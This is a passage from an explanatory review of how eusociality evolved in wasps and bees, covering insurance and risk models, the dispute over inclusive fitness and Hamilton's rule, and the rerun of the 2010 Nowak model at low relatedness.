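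The effect of a lone mother's death on her young is less certain than the theory suggests. *Major benefits of guarding behavior in subsocial bees* (2016) notes that no earlier study had removed mothers from nests of solitary stinging wasps or bees to test their role. Studies of naturally orphaned nests had too few observations and gave ambiguous results. If many orphaned young survive without care, the lone mother's 0.40 in the worked example is too low and the advantage of helping is smaller.

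### When the mother gains and the daughter does not

The small carpenter bee *Ceratina calcarata* provides a test in a species with very simple societies. It lives in eastern North America and produces one brood a year. All mothers care for their young for an extended period, but some also raise a worker daughter, who helps feed and defend the brood late in the season. A mother controls the sex of her offspring by fertilising an egg or not, and their size by how much pollen she supplies.

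Shell and Rehan (2018), in *The price of insurance*, used brood records, behavioural observations and genetic estimates of relatedness to compare nests with and without a worker. Mothers with a worker had higher fitness, and their brood was more likely to survive. The worker daughters, however, gained little fitness on average through their relatives, and they never produce offspring of their own.

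Under Hamilton's rule, a mother can gain from her daughter staying to help even when the daughter would do better by leaving. A mother is related by 1/2 to her offspring and by 1/4 to her grandchildren. If she has mated once, her daughter breaks even when she adds as many siblings as the number of young she could raise alone. The mother gains if the daughter adds more than half that number. Suppose that the daughter could raise five young alone or add four siblings at home. Her inclusive fitness is 2.5 if she leaves and 2 if she stays, but her mother gains 1.25 from five grandchildren and 2 from four more offspring.

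A mother can also push a daughter towards helping by limiting her food. A small female may raise few young alone, so helping may become her best option, even if she would have done better by breeding had she been well fed. Field points out that such manipulation could not normally have evolved before helping did, since a mother gains nothing from a small daughter who does not respond by helping. Manipulation may therefore better explain how mothers spread or strengthened helping than how helping began.

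Shell and Rehan conclude that evidence from the bees supports a role for both inclusive fitness and assured returns, with maternal manipulation as the immediate cause of helping. Siblings were more closely related in nests with a worker than in nests without one, although mothers in both kinds of nest may mate with several males. This fits the view that relatedness matters even where mothers control helping. But the mothers determined which nests had workers, so some of the difference in success between the two kinds of nest could come from differences between the mothers rather than from the help.

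### Does producing workers make a lineage riskier?

One model implies that social life is riskier than solitary life, although insurance seems to make it safer. Fu, Kocher and Nowak (2014), in *Risk management of solitary and eusocial reproduction*, argue that eusociality carries high risk and high reward, which would explain why it is rare. As in the 2010 model, a queen benefits only once her colony reaches a critical size, and the colony fails when she dies. Their model leaves out males and worker deaths.

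Fu and colleagues asked how likely one founder's lineage is to die out. This probability can matter more than average growth when a mutation first appears in a single female. A solitary female has *b*₀/*d*₀ offspring on average, where *b*₀ is her birth rate and *d*₀ her death rate. If that number is above 1, her lineage dies out with probability *d*₀/*b*₀.

In the simplest case, a colony contains at most a queen and one worker. A eusocial founder has more daughters who found nests, on average, than a solitary female does if

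*b*/*d* > 1 + *b*₀/*d*₀

where *b* and *d* are the rates for a queen with a worker. But her lineage is less likely to die out only if

*b*/*d* > (*b*₀/*d*₀)(1 + *b*₀/*d*₀)

If a solitary female has three offspring on average, *b*/*d* must exceed 4 to meet the first condition and 12 to meet the second. Between 4 and 12, the eusocial strategy produces more founders on average but is more likely to leave no descendants.

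When the queen needs two workers before she benefits, even unlimited rewards may not be enough. Take a solitary female who has two offspring on average. She has a 2/3 chance of producing her next offspring before she dies, and her lineage has a 1/2 chance of dying out. Suppose a eusocial founder keeps every daughter until she has two workers, after which the colony lasts forever. Her chance of producing both workers before she dies is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so her lineage fails 56% of the time, compared with 50% for the solitary female.

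With this threshold, the solitary strategy is always safer if a solitary female has more than about 1.62 offspring on average. Fu and colleagues also let the benefits rise along an S-shaped curve as the colony approached the threshold. This helped eusociality, but the solitary strategy was still safer in some conditions, however large the eventual benefits.

They use the result to explain why bees seem to have lost eusociality more often than they gained it, with at least nine losses on a very rough estimate. They also cite the sweat bee *Lasioglossum albipes* as evidence that the rewards of eusociality can be large. Its solitary nests produce two or three breeding females, and its eusocial nests 12 to 20. But eusocial nests also contain workers, so the gain per adult is smaller than these totals suggest.

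### How inheritance and gradual benefits remove the trade-off

In the model of Fu and colleagues, a queen's death destroys everything her helpers have done, so relatives cannot finish the work, as life insurance requires. In wasps and bees without distinct castes, a worker normally takes over the egg-laying when the queen dies. In *Queuing for dominance*, Bridge and Field studied this succession in hover wasps by removing one dominant female after another from 56 nests. The position usually passes to the oldest surviving female, though a younger one sometimes takes it.

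Field and Toyoizumi therefore assume that a worker can replace a dead queen, that each additional worker raises the colony's birth rate by the same amount, and that workers die at the same rate as solitary females. The table applies these changes to the founder from the example above, whose colony is still safe forever once it has two workers.

| Strategy | Chance that the lineage dies out |
|---|---|
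| Solitary | 50% |
| Eusocial, with the colony failing when the queen dies | 56% |
| Same, but a worker can inherit the egg-laying | 43% |
| Same as the 56% case, but the first worker doubles the birth rate | 47% |
| Same as the 56% case, but workers can die | 60% |
| All three changes | 43% |

Field and Toyoizumi found the same pattern in a fuller model where colonies can still fail after reaching their maximum size. In their main example, a solitary female has a birth rate of 0.12 and a death rate of 0.1, and a colony contains at most three females. Inheritance alone made eusociality more productive and less likely to die out than solitary nesting, and so did a steady increase in the birth rate. Worker deaths had the opposite effect. When the model included all three, eusociality did better than solitary nesting whatever proportion of daughters stayed.

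This result depends on how much each worker contributes. In the main example, a worker adds 0.165 to the birth rate, more than the 0.12 she would achieve alone. If she added less than 0.12, solitary nesting would do better. This is Hamilton's rule for a population without males, in which *r* is 1. Field and Toyoizumi therefore show that producing workers is not inherently too risky. Their model does not explain why a worker would be more productive at home, but life insurance is one possible reason.

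Evidence from living species supports their assumptions about colony growth. In the main groups of simple eusocial wasps and bees, productivity rises with the first one or two workers, often linearly. In the sweat bee *Halictus scabiosae*, each of the first four workers added about the same amount, and later workers added less.

Replacing a queen can still harm a colony. After researchers removed queens from paper wasp colonies, aggression rose and nests grew more slowly for a time. In an experiment on the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, workers that replaced the queen produced about as many offspring as the original foundresses, but their nestmates foraged less and the offspring weighed less in total. This species has long been social, and its workers may be worse at replacing a queen than the first helpers were.

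Even if a helper can replace a dead queen without any loss, sharing a nest carries the risk that a predator will kill the whole group. Suppose that two daughters reproduce equally well together or apart, and that predators destroy half of all nests before either daughter has young. If the daughters share a nest, they leave no young with probability 1/2. If they nest separately, they both fail with probability 1/4. Their average output is the same either way, but nesting separately spreads the risk.

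Helping may evolve at lower relatedness when the environment changes unpredictably, according to a 2018 model described in a University of Exeter news release. Whether risk favours leaving or staying may therefore depend on whether it mainly threatens individual adults, whole nests or the food supply.

### Why insurance is common but eusociality is rare

Field considers the benefits of insurance mostly well supported, but only a small proportion of nest-building wasps and bees are eusocial. High adult mortality and long periods of offspring care cannot fully explain why some species are eusocial and others are not if many solitary species have both. Field and Toyoizumi question whether eusociality is rare enough to need a special explanation. By their count, it has evolved more than 20 times in insects, while powered flight has evolved only four times in all animals.

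Field later suggested that the first helpers may have been inefficient. If a daughter only forages and her mother only lays eggs, each may have to double her output for the pair to match two independent breeders. In one solitary digger wasp, a female spends about a third of her resources on eggs and two-thirds on food for her young. In theory, she could lay three times as many eggs if she stopped foraging. But a helper who stopped laying could collect only 50% more food, so the pair would have more eggs than they could feed.

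Solitary females may also lack the flexibility to work together. Two females of the digger wasp *Ammophila* sometimes feed the same larva because one has replaced the other's egg with her own. Each brings as much food as a lone mother would, so they produce one unusually heavy offspring instead of saving food for another. Even if relatives can finish a helper's work after she dies, this does not make up for her work adding little in the first place.

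## The rebuttals of 2011 and the quarrel over inclusive fitness as a method

Fortress defense and life insurance both explain how the benefit of helping can outweigh its cost, and both assume that a helper has a single benefit, *b*, and a single cost, *c*. In 2010, Nowak and colleagues denied that biologists can usually assign her such numbers. They also offered a model of eusociality and attacked inclusive fitness theory as a method. Several replies defended the theory in 2011.

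The quarrel over inclusive fitness as a method is separate from the one about what caused eusociality. Nowak and colleagues say in their supplement that they do not discuss what kin selection may imply apart from inclusive fitness theory, and Birch observes that both camps accept kin selection as a real process.

### The charges of 2010

Nowak and colleagues argue that an exact inclusive-fitness calculation requires conditions that natural populations are unlikely to meet. One is weak selection, meaning that all individuals have almost the same fitness. A gene that only slightly raises a daughter's chance of becoming a worker can have a weak effect on fitness, even though sterility itself looks like a strong one.

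The inclusive fitness method also requires that the effects of different acts simply sum and that each act involve only two individuals. Many tasks in an insect colony need several workers at once, who together may achieve more than the sum of what each could do alone. Finally, the method can handle only special population structures. If the structure changes over time, for example, any two individuals must compete equally for the chance to reproduce, however far apart they live.

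Nowak and colleagues add that the method offers no insight even where it works, because standard natural selection theory gives the same condition. They also deny that it is simpler. If a helper saves her sister's brood, for example, the survivors may take nest sites from other young, and a correct calculation has to include those losses.

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson conclude that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". In many models, cooperation spreads when some quantity exceeds *c*/*b*, but that quantity is usually not relatedness, even in the simplest spatial models. Two populations can also have the same relatedness and differ in whether cooperation evolves, so measuring relatedness without a model reveals little about whether it will. By their account, nobody had derived an inclusive-fitness formula for a real case and then measured every quantity in it.

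### Two guards who do more together

A small example shows why fixed values of *b* and *c* can fail. Two related females share a nest, and both can breed. If only one guards, she loses three offspring and her partner gains two. If both guard, they can keep out an enemy that neither could stop alone, and each has two more offspring than if neither had guarded.

A guard therefore gives her partner two extra offspring if the partner does not guard, and five if she does. By guarding, she loses three offspring of her own in the first case and none in the second. With *r* = 1/2, Hamilton's rule never favours guarding if we use the figures for a lone guard (1 is less than 3), and always favours it if we use the figures for a pair (2.5 is more than 0).

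Neither answer is right. Suppose offspring inherit their mother's behaviour unchanged, and kinship gives half of all females a partner of their own type and the rest a random one. If a share *x* of the population guards, a guard's partner also guards with probability 1/2 + *x*/2, and a non-guard's partner guards with probability *x*/2. Guards then gain 2.5*x* − 0.5 offspring on average, and non-guards gain *x*. Guarding spreads only if more than a third of females already guard.

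### The record of predictions

Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011) wrote the reply with 137 signatories, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*. They denied that the theory needs weak selection, additive or pairwise effects, or special population structures. They thought Nowak and colleagues had confused a general theory with simplified models of particular cases. The 2010 model had special assumptions of its own, including a single gene that controls both leaving and helping. Abbot and colleagues also saw no problem with inclusive fitness giving the same predictions as other methods, since it is based on population genetics.

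Nowak and colleagues had called the theory's achievements over four decades "meagre". Abbot and colleagues answered by listing 16 research areas in which it had guided both correlational and experimental studies, from parasite virulence to alarm calls. Their main example was sex allocation, the division of resources between males and females. In an ant colony whose queen has mated once, workers are three times as closely related to sisters as to brothers, so they gain by investing more in sisters. If the queen has mated with two equally successful males, workers are only twice as closely related to sisters and should favour them less. Abbot and colleagues count this effect of mating frequency among the theory's successful predictions.

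They report that the theory has explained up to 96% of the variation in sex ratios in comparisons across species and 66% in studies within species. The average for all studies in ecology and evolution is 5.4%. The comparison favours the theory because it sets some of the theory's best results against an average, but it is still hard to call such results meagre.

The sex-ratio results are good evidence that relatedness affects how insects behave. They are weaker evidence for the method, since any other correct method should make the same predictions. Abbot and colleagues consider inclusive fitness practical because it yields testable predictions even when nobody knows the genes behind a trait. But most of their examples from eusocial insects, such as worker policing and the killing of queens, come from established societies and provide little evidence about how the first helpers evolved.

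Herre and Wcislo's *In defence of inclusive fitness theory* (2011) also objected to the dismissal of Hamilton's insight. Boomsma and colleagues relied on the evidence for full-sibling families. Bourke, another defender of the theory, later reviewed 12 studies that had explicitly tested Hamilton's rule. Whether such tests make sense depends on how biologists define *b* and *c*.

### A rule that always holds

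Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild, who had all signed the reply by Abbot and colleagues, defended a version of the rule that does not require effects to be additive. This version, which Queller had introduced in 1992, defines *b* and *c* by regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight-line formula to data.

*The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* sets out the derivation, which starts with the Price equation. If there is no mutation and both versions of a gene have an equal chance of entering eggs and sperm, the change in the gene's frequency over one generation is

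Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*)/*w̄*

Here *w* is an individual's number of offspring, *w̄* is the population average, and *p* is the frequency of the gene within the individual. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *p*), is positive if carriers have more offspring than others. The next step is to fit the formula

*w* = *α* − *cp* + *bp*′ + *e*

where *α* is baseline fitness, *p*′ is the gene's average frequency in the individual's social partners, and *e* is whatever the formula fails to explain. The regression chooses the *b* and *c* that fit the population best. Substituting this formula into the Price equation gives

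Δ*p̄* = (*rb* − *c*) × Var(*p*)/*w̄*

The variance Var(*p*) and average fitness are both positive, so the gene spreads exactly when *rb* exceeds *c*. The effects do not have to be additive, because regression leaves *e* uncorrelated with *p*, and *e* drops out of the result.

Applied to the two guards, the regression gives *b* = 3 + *x* and *c* = 2 − *x*.

| Share of females that guard | *b* by regression | *c* by regression | *rb* | Result |
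|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | Guarding declines |
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Guarding declines |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Guarding spreads |
| 80% | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | Guarding spreads |
| Close to 100% | 4 | 1 | 2 | Guarding spreads |

The rule is now right at every frequency, but its *b* and *c* no longer describe what a guard does. When nearly all females guard, almost every guard gives her partner five offspring and loses none of her own, whereas the regression yields a benefit of four and a cost of one.

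### Does the rule predict or explain anything?

In 2013, Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson argued that the regression version of Hamilton's rule cannot predict evolution. To calculate *r*, *b* and *c* exactly, a biologist must know every individual's genes and number of offspring, and that information gives the change in gene frequency directly. Birch agrees and compares the rule to a US presidential election. A candidate wins if and only if she gets more than 269 electoral votes, but we would not say the state-by-state count predicts the national result.

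Allen, Nowak and Wilson also argued that the regression cannot distinguish correlation from causation. They imagined a "hanger-on" trait, whose bearers seek out individuals of high fitness. Partners of hangers-on therefore tend to have many offspring, so the regression gives the trait a positive *b*, although hangers-on help nobody. The example shows that *b* may not measure help, but Birch notes that *rb* equals *c* in this case, so Hamilton's rule still correctly implies that selection does not spread the trait.

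Causal claims are still possible, but they need more than a regression. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) notes that Otsuka and Okasha gave the Price equation a causal reading by using formal methods for counterfactual analysis, which work out what would happen if one factor changed. Similar work exists for kin selection. Wild and West take the simpler approach of assuming that social behaviour causes differences in fitness and using regression to describe those effects.

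The philosophers Birch and Okasha trace some of the disagreement to different definitions of cost and benefit. Some biologists define them by regression, and others by comparing what happens with and without the act. On the second definition, Hamilton's rule can fail, as it does for the two guards. So there is less conflict than it seems between the 2010 claim that the rule almost never holds and the claim by Abbot and colleagues that inclusive fitness is as general as natural selection.

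Birch also distinguishes Hamilton's rule from inclusive fitness, which Hamilton defined as a property of an individual. Calculating inclusive fitness means crediting each offspring to the individual whose behaviour produced it. When two guards save a brood that neither could have saved alone, there is no correct way to divide the credit, and crediting each guard with the whole brood would count the same young twice. Birch therefore thinks the critics are right that inclusive fitness requires additive effects. Even *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, which defends the concept, accepts that it is undefined to the extent that effects are strictly non-additive. But Birch thinks the assumptions behind inclusive fitness are approximately true under the kind of weak selection that Hamilton thought responsible for complex adaptations.

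He finds the regression rule useful for sorting explanations. If helping reduces a helper's lifetime reproduction, it can spread by selection only through benefits to relatives or other carriers of the gene. If it increases her own reproduction, it may need no such benefits, and some cases combine the two. Any other explanation requires a process other than selection between organisms, such as chance or migration. This classification covers both sterile soldiers and hover wasps waiting to inherit a nest, but biologists can't use it to work out which nests are worth defending or how long a mother is likely to live.

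### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, accepts that the regression rule always gets the direction of selection right, but denies that this makes it special. He shows that biologists can fit many formulas besides a straight line, and that each produces its own correct rule. Even a formula that ignores social partners gives the right direction, because it counts every effect of a partner as part of the gene's apparent effect on its bearer.

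He illustrates the danger with simulated data on a non-social trait. The gene's true effect on fitness was quadratic, with no linear part, but a straight-line fit gave a linear effect of 0.984. The Price equation based on that fit still matched the change in gene frequency exactly, so the equation can be correct even when its coefficients are wrong about the biology.

Van Veelen's solution is to choose the formula that fits the case. When the effects of two individuals interact, this gives a rule that Queller had proposed in 1985:

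*r* × *b*₁ + *r*₂ × *b*₂ > *c*

For the guards, *b*₁ is the two offspring that a lone guard gives her partner, *b*₂ is the three extra offspring that each gets if both guard, and *c* is 3. The second relatedness, *r*₂, is the probability that a guard's partner also guards, which equals *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*. As guarding spreads, the benefits and costs stay the same and only *r*₂ changes. Van Veelen treats constant benefits and costs as a sign that the formula is suitable. If there is no interaction, *b*₂ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary form of Hamilton's rule.

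He concludes that biologists should ask which version of Hamilton's rule suits which behaviour, rather than whether the rule holds, since the regression version cannot fail. In his replies to reviewers, he therefore calls the 12 tests in Bourke's review misguided. That criticism applies to tests of the rule as a whole, and he agrees that it may not much affect studies of whether more relatedness leads to more cooperation.

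In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice how altruism and evolution can work in tandem* (2025), van Veelen says that his result closes the debate. The journal *eLife* was more reserved, calling the first version of his paper valuable and convincing but "not entirely new". One reviewer welcomed a possible step towards reconciliation, since a harsh critic of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it, but doubted that field biologists could estimate the additional quantities when they rarely measure all three in the ordinary Hamilton's rule.

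Benjamin Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomed the new framework because its terms can describe real interactions better. But he pointed out that, like the regression rule he had criticised in 2013, it does not predict the outcome of selection, because the biologist has to know the change in gene frequency before fitting the formula.

Defenders still use the older version. Wild and West use one *b* and one *c* and let both depend on the population's average behaviour, the kind of variation that van Veelen considers a sign of the wrong formula. Their worked example, a model of animals that leave their birthplace, also assumes small effects, which amounts to weak selection. So one of the 2010 paper's conditions still applies to some practical calculations, even if the general theory does not need it.

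Wild and West spend most of their paper answering a different challenge. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions had argued that inclusive fitness cannot explain extreme altruism, and proposed adding back the help an individual receives. In one of their cases, animals form pairs in which one member has two offspring if the other helps. If we remove all help received from the calculation, breeding counts for nothing and helping counts for 2*r*, so everyone should prefer to help. Wild and West reply that Hamilton meant to remove only the effects of differences between an individual's social surroundings and the population average. If help from a partner is normal, a breeder keeps credit for her two offspring and does better than a helper.

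Some theorists avoid the problem by calculating how the behaviour of others changes each recipient's own reproduction. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) recommends this approach, called the direct fitness method. It can handle several actors at once and needs fewer special assumptions, though inclusive fitness may be more intuitive because it assigns the consequences of a behaviour to the individual that caused them. Both methods include relatedness, so switching to direct fitness does not remove it from the explanation.

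### Which parts matter for eusociality

Whether inclusive fitness is the simplest or most general method has no bearing on why termites have soldiers. The complaint that the regression form of Hamilton's rule cannot make predictions limits what biologists can claim for the rule, but it is not evidence that workers could evolve among unrelated individuals.

The criticism of additive effects does matter, because early helpers may have achieved little until there were several of them. For the two guards, the relatedness needed for guarding to spread depends on how common it already is:

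| Share of females that guard | Relatedness needed |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | more than 0.60 |
| One third | more than 0.50 |
| One half | more than 0.43 |
| Close to 100% | slightly above 0 |

In this example, high relatedness matters most when guarding is new, and much lower relatedness is enough to maintain it. This fits the view that close kinship matters most at the origin of helping, but also supports the ecological argument, since the thresholds depend entirely on what guards can achieve alone and together. However, guards benefit partly by having more offspring of their own, which a sterile worker cannot do, so relatedness close to 0 would not be enough for her.

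The warning about correlation matters too, because a regression on living colonies cannot show whether their ancestors needed close kinship or merely had it.

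## Is relatedness a cause? The 2010 model rerun at low relatedness

In living colonies, close kinship and the benefits of a shared nest usually occur together, but in a model a biologist can change one and hold the other fixed. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson did not vary relatedness in their 2010 model, where every worker helped her own mother. Xiaoyun Liao, Stephen Rong and David Queller did so five years later in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*. They accepted the 2010 method as valid and kept its equations, so their results cannot be attributed to a different kind of mathematics.

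The rerun tested three conclusions of the 2010 paper: that relatedness does not drive eusociality, that workers are extensions of their queen, and that eusociality is very hard to evolve.

### Mixing daughters between nests

Liao and colleagues started from the version of the model without males. Daughters in this version are genetically identical to their mother, so relatedness is always 1. Daughters with the eusocial gene stay as workers with probability *q*.

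They then added a step in which some daughters change nests before the daughters stay or leave. Each daughter is with her own mother with probability *r* and with a random mother otherwise. She is identical to her own mother and no more similar to a random one than chance would make her, so *r* is also her relatedness to the mother she might help, in the sense that Hamilton's rule requires.

The mixing determines who gets the help. Suppose that mothers with the eusocial gene produce 10% of all daughters.

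| *r* | Share of daughters with the eusocial gene in a eusocial mother's nest | Share in a solitary mother's nest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 8% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

The gap between the two shares always equals *r*. As it narrows, eusocial mothers lose their advantage in helpers, and more of the help goes to mothers who lack the gene and compete with those who have it.

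Liao and colleagues looked for combinations of *r* and the queen's birth rate at which eusociality could win for at least one value of *q*. They kept the other values from the 2010 model's main example, in which a queen benefits only once she has two workers, and her death rate then falls to a tenth. Lower relatedness required a higher birth rate. At *r* = 0, eusociality failed even when workers multiplied the queen's birth rate by 1,000, from 0.5 to 500.

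An even higher birth rate for queens with workers would not have helped the eusocial type. At *r* = 0, both kinds of mother acquire workers at the same rate, so they produce equally many daughters on average. All the solitary daughters breed, but only a share 1 − *q* of the eusocial daughters do. If *q* is 0.5, the eusocial type founds half as many new nests per daughter as the solitary type, whether a queen with workers has a birth rate of 4 or 500.

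Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson claimed in 2010 that grouping by family can speed up the spread of eusocial genes but does not cause it, and Wilson repeated this in a 2012 book. If relatedness affected only the speed, eusociality would have spread slowly at *r* = 0, but it died out. The three conceded in 2011 that relatedness affects evolution because it is an aspect of population structure, but they did not specify how. In their own model, with the gene acting in daughters, relatedness affects whether eusociality can evolve at all.

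### When the mother decides

The 2010 paper described workers as robots built by the queen, although the gene in its model acted in the daughters. Liao and colleagues therefore built a second version for comparison, in which the gene acts in the mother. After daughters change nests as before, a eusocial mother keeps a share *q* of the daughters now in her nest, whatever genes they carry, and a solitary mother sends them all away.

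Eusociality evolved under much broader conditions in this version, and lower relatedness made its evolution easier instead of harder. The two versions gave the same result only at *r* = 1.

To see why, suppose a worker gives up *C* daughters of her own and adds *B* daughters to the output of the mother she helps. If we ignore colony size and population growth, a gene acting in the worker spreads when *rB* > *C*, because the mother is likely to pass it on only if she is related to the worker. A gene acting in the mother spreads when *B* > *rC*, because the mother produces the extra daughters herself, and the worker's lost daughters reduce the gene's spread only to the extent that the worker is likely to carry it.

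| *r* | Daughters a worker must add for each one she gives up, if her own genes decide | If the mother's genes decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | more than 2 | more than 0.5 |
| 0.25 | more than 4 | more than 0.25 |
| 0 | no number is enough | any number is enough |

Between the two thresholds, selection on mothers favours helping and selection on daughters favours leaving. At *r* = 0.5, for example, they conflict over a worker who adds one daughter for each of her own that she gives up. The model understates this conflict in close families because it has no fathers. Without fathers, a mother and daughter can be genetically identical, which removes the conflict that would exist in an ordinary family.

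This makes it hard to treat workers as part of the queen's reproductive strategy. If the workers' own genes determine whether they stay, the outcome can differ from what is best for the queen.

The result at *r* = 0 also qualifies the claim that workers can evolve only where they help relatives. That claim holds if the worker's own genes determine whether she reproduces. Under maternal control, a worker can lose her reproduction to an unrelated individual, because that individual carries the gene responsible and gains from it. Hamilton's rule still applies, but the actor is now the mother, and her own reproduction is not reduced.

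This route works only if daughters cannot resist. Staying does not help an unrelated worker pass on her genes, so any gene that let her escape would spread.

Liao and colleagues think the historical evidence also counts against coercion. If early queens could have forced unrelated young to work, low relatedness would have been the easiest path to eusociality, yet the 2008 comparative study found that high relatedness was the probable ancestral state in every lineage it covered. This is a reasonable argument against the coercion of unrelated young, but a much weaker one against mothers coercing their own daughters, who would have been close relatives anyway.

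### How large a gain eusociality needs

In the 2010 model's main example, daughters stay with the same probability in every colony. Liao and colleagues traced much of the eightfold increase required in that example to workers who contribute nothing, either because they are still the colony's only worker or because it already has two others.

They changed these assumptions while keeping *r* at 1.

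| Change to the 2010 example | Birth rate at which eusociality can evolve | Increase over a solitary mother |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 times |
| Daughters stay only while the colony is small | 3 | 6 times |
| The first worker gives half the benefit of two | 1.5 | 3 times |
| Both changes, but workers do not affect the queen's death rate | 1.6 | 3.2 times |

Both changes are plausible. A daughter could avoid a full colony without counting her nestmates by responding to how often she bumps into other adults or how hungry the larvae are. A single worker can be useful if either she or her mother guards the nest while the other forages.

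The last row allows a rough comparison with Hamilton's rule. A worker gives up a birth rate of 0.5. If two workers raise the queen's rate from 0.5 to 1.5, each adds 0.5, so at *r* = 1 helping should break even. In the model, eusociality failed at a queen's rate of 1.5 and succeeded at 1.6. Nowak and Allen reject the comparison because it leaves out deaths and values daughters who stay the same as daughters who leave. Liao and colleagues did not know whether the close match was general, so it suggests that the two methods roughly agree but does not prove that they are equivalent.

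Nowak and Allen also point out that the 2010 paper already included a formula for the smallest gain that could be enough, and that none of the new values falls below it. With the death rates of the main example, that minimum is about 1.6 times the solitary rate. They are right that the mathematics does not conflict. But the 2010 paper based its conclusion that eusociality needs "very favorable parameters" on examples where the first worker was usually useless, and an eightfold requirement gives a very different impression from a threefold one.

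How hard eusociality is to evolve therefore depends on what the first workers can do in real nests. Field evidence from simple societies mostly favours the version of the model in which eusociality evolves more easily, since productivity often rises linearly from the first worker. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* suggests that returns can instead increase with scale, in which case a lone worker may provide less than half of what two provide.

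### Does any insect live like this?

Nowak and Allen's reply to the rerun was mostly about biology. Liao and colleagues had suggested three ways mixing could happen: mothers could lay eggs in other nests, young could move between nests, or one female could take over another's nest. Nowak and Allen argue that none of the three fits both the equations and the insects' biology.

If mothers swap eggs, a value of *r* below 0.5 means that most of a mother's eggs are in other females' nests while she raises theirs. Liao and colleagues had cited Jeremy Field's 1992 review of wasps and bees that lay in one another's nests. Nowak and Allen note that the review reports only small percentages of such eggs in three species: 2%, 7% and 0–15%. Even at 15%, *r* in the model would be 0.85. By the simplified calculation above, a worker would then have to add about 1.18 daughters for each one she gave up, which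 is a small obstacle.

If daughters move, the solitary ancestor must have behaved oddly, because some of its daughters would have travelled to another nest and then left it to breed, making the first journey pointless. The mutation for eusociality would then have had to suppress the second departure without affecting the first. In the model, a colony also receives a replacement as soon as a daughter moves away, and the newcomers can never inherit the nest. The equations do not include females who take over nests.

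Nowak and Allen find the version with maternal control no more realistic. They describe a solitary ancestor in which potential workers already move between nests and offer to help, but mothers turn them away until a mutation makes the mothers accept them. This is somewhat unfair, because the gene in that version does not affect daughters, so they make no offers. But the version does require mothers to hold other females' daughters against the daughters' interests, and neither side gives an example of a solitary insect that does so.

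The criticisms are good reasons not to read the rerun as a history of any insect. However, Liao and colleagues said they were examining the logic of the 2010 claims, not modeling a particular organism. Changing a factor, even artificially, is enough to learn whether it has an effect in a model. Realism matters if someone wants to conclude that low relatedness actually prevented certain species from becoming eusocial.

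There is some evidence that relatedness varies enough for this to have happened. The biologist Jerry Coyne asked Phil Ward, an entomologist at the University of California, about the mixing, and reported his answer in *The kin selection argument continues, with those denying its importance holding firm* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015). Ward thought the model "a bit contrived", but he also thought that non-social bees and wasps take over and share nests often enough for relatedness to vary significantly among the individuals that interact. This is one expert's informal opinion, and it doesn't establish how often such groups came close to *r* = 0.

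### Can one number stand for population structure?

Nowak and Allen also say that the first result can be explained without the concept of relatedness. Mixing gives solitary mothers some eusocial daughters who help them, and it gives eusocial mothers some solitary daughters who do not, so the eusocial type does worse. This is correct, but it describes what *r* measures. In the first table above, relatedness is the difference between how often eusocial mothers and solitary mothers have daughters with the gene for helping, so an explanation in terms of only the mothers and their helpers still depends on it.

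They have a better point when they object to assuming that every way of lowering relatedness has the same effect. Two populations can have the same average relatedness but differ in who competes with whom or who can inherit a nest. Birch, who defends Hamilton's rule as a framework, agrees that the way relatedness arises can affect whether a social trait is stable. He therefore thinks a causal explanation must include whatever makes relatedness positive, such as limited movement from the birthplace or kin recognition, as well as the value of *r*.

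Queller and colleagues replied that groups with low relatedness exist and can form in many ways. They challenged Nowak and Allen to show a reasonable way to lower relatedness without making eusociality harder to evolve.

Two models of multiple mating come close to meeting this challenge. But helpers in Nonacs's model keep a chance to inherit the nest, and workers in Olejarz and colleagues' model have already lost the ability to mate. Nowak and Allen, who had said that comparing single with multiple mating would be more meaningful, helped build the second model a few months after the exchange. Neither model has workers evolving at zero relatedness, so the challenge remains unmet for the origin of workers that permanently give up breeding.

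### The same relatedness in every candidate species

Nowak and Allen's most important objection would apply even to a perfectly realistic rerun. The 2010 paper addressed which of many species with equal relatedness would become eusocial, and relatedness cannot explain why only some of them do if it is the same in all of them. Showing that imaginary species with a great deal of mixing would be less likely to become eusocial does not help explain why one real wasp has workers and a similar one does not.

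Queller and colleagues replied that if relatedness is not a cause because a modeler can hold it constant, then ecological factors such as the queen's birth rate are not causes either. In the rerun, they could hold the birth and death rates constant and change only relatedness, which then determined whether eusociality evolved.

The two sides use "cause" differently. Liao and colleagues call relatedness a cause because changing it changes the likelihood that eusociality evolves. Nowak and Allen ask which factor explains the differences within one particular set of species. A factor can meet the first standard but fail the second if it would make a difference but does not vary within that set.

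Philosophers of biology have discussed a similar problem with genes. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, calls a factor an actual difference-maker if it varies in a population and its variation accounts for differences in the outcome, which gives researchers a reason to concentrate on some causes and treat others as background. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, agrees that this focus is sometimes justified, but denies that it gives genes a higher standing than the other causes of a trait. Similarly, Nowak and Allen may be justified in focusing on ecology when they compare equally related species, but they cannot infer that relatedness is not a cause.

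*Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke, 2014) makes the same distinction in biological terms. Positive relatedness is necessary for altruism, and variation in *r*, *b* or *c* can then determine which species or populations evolve it.

### Four cases

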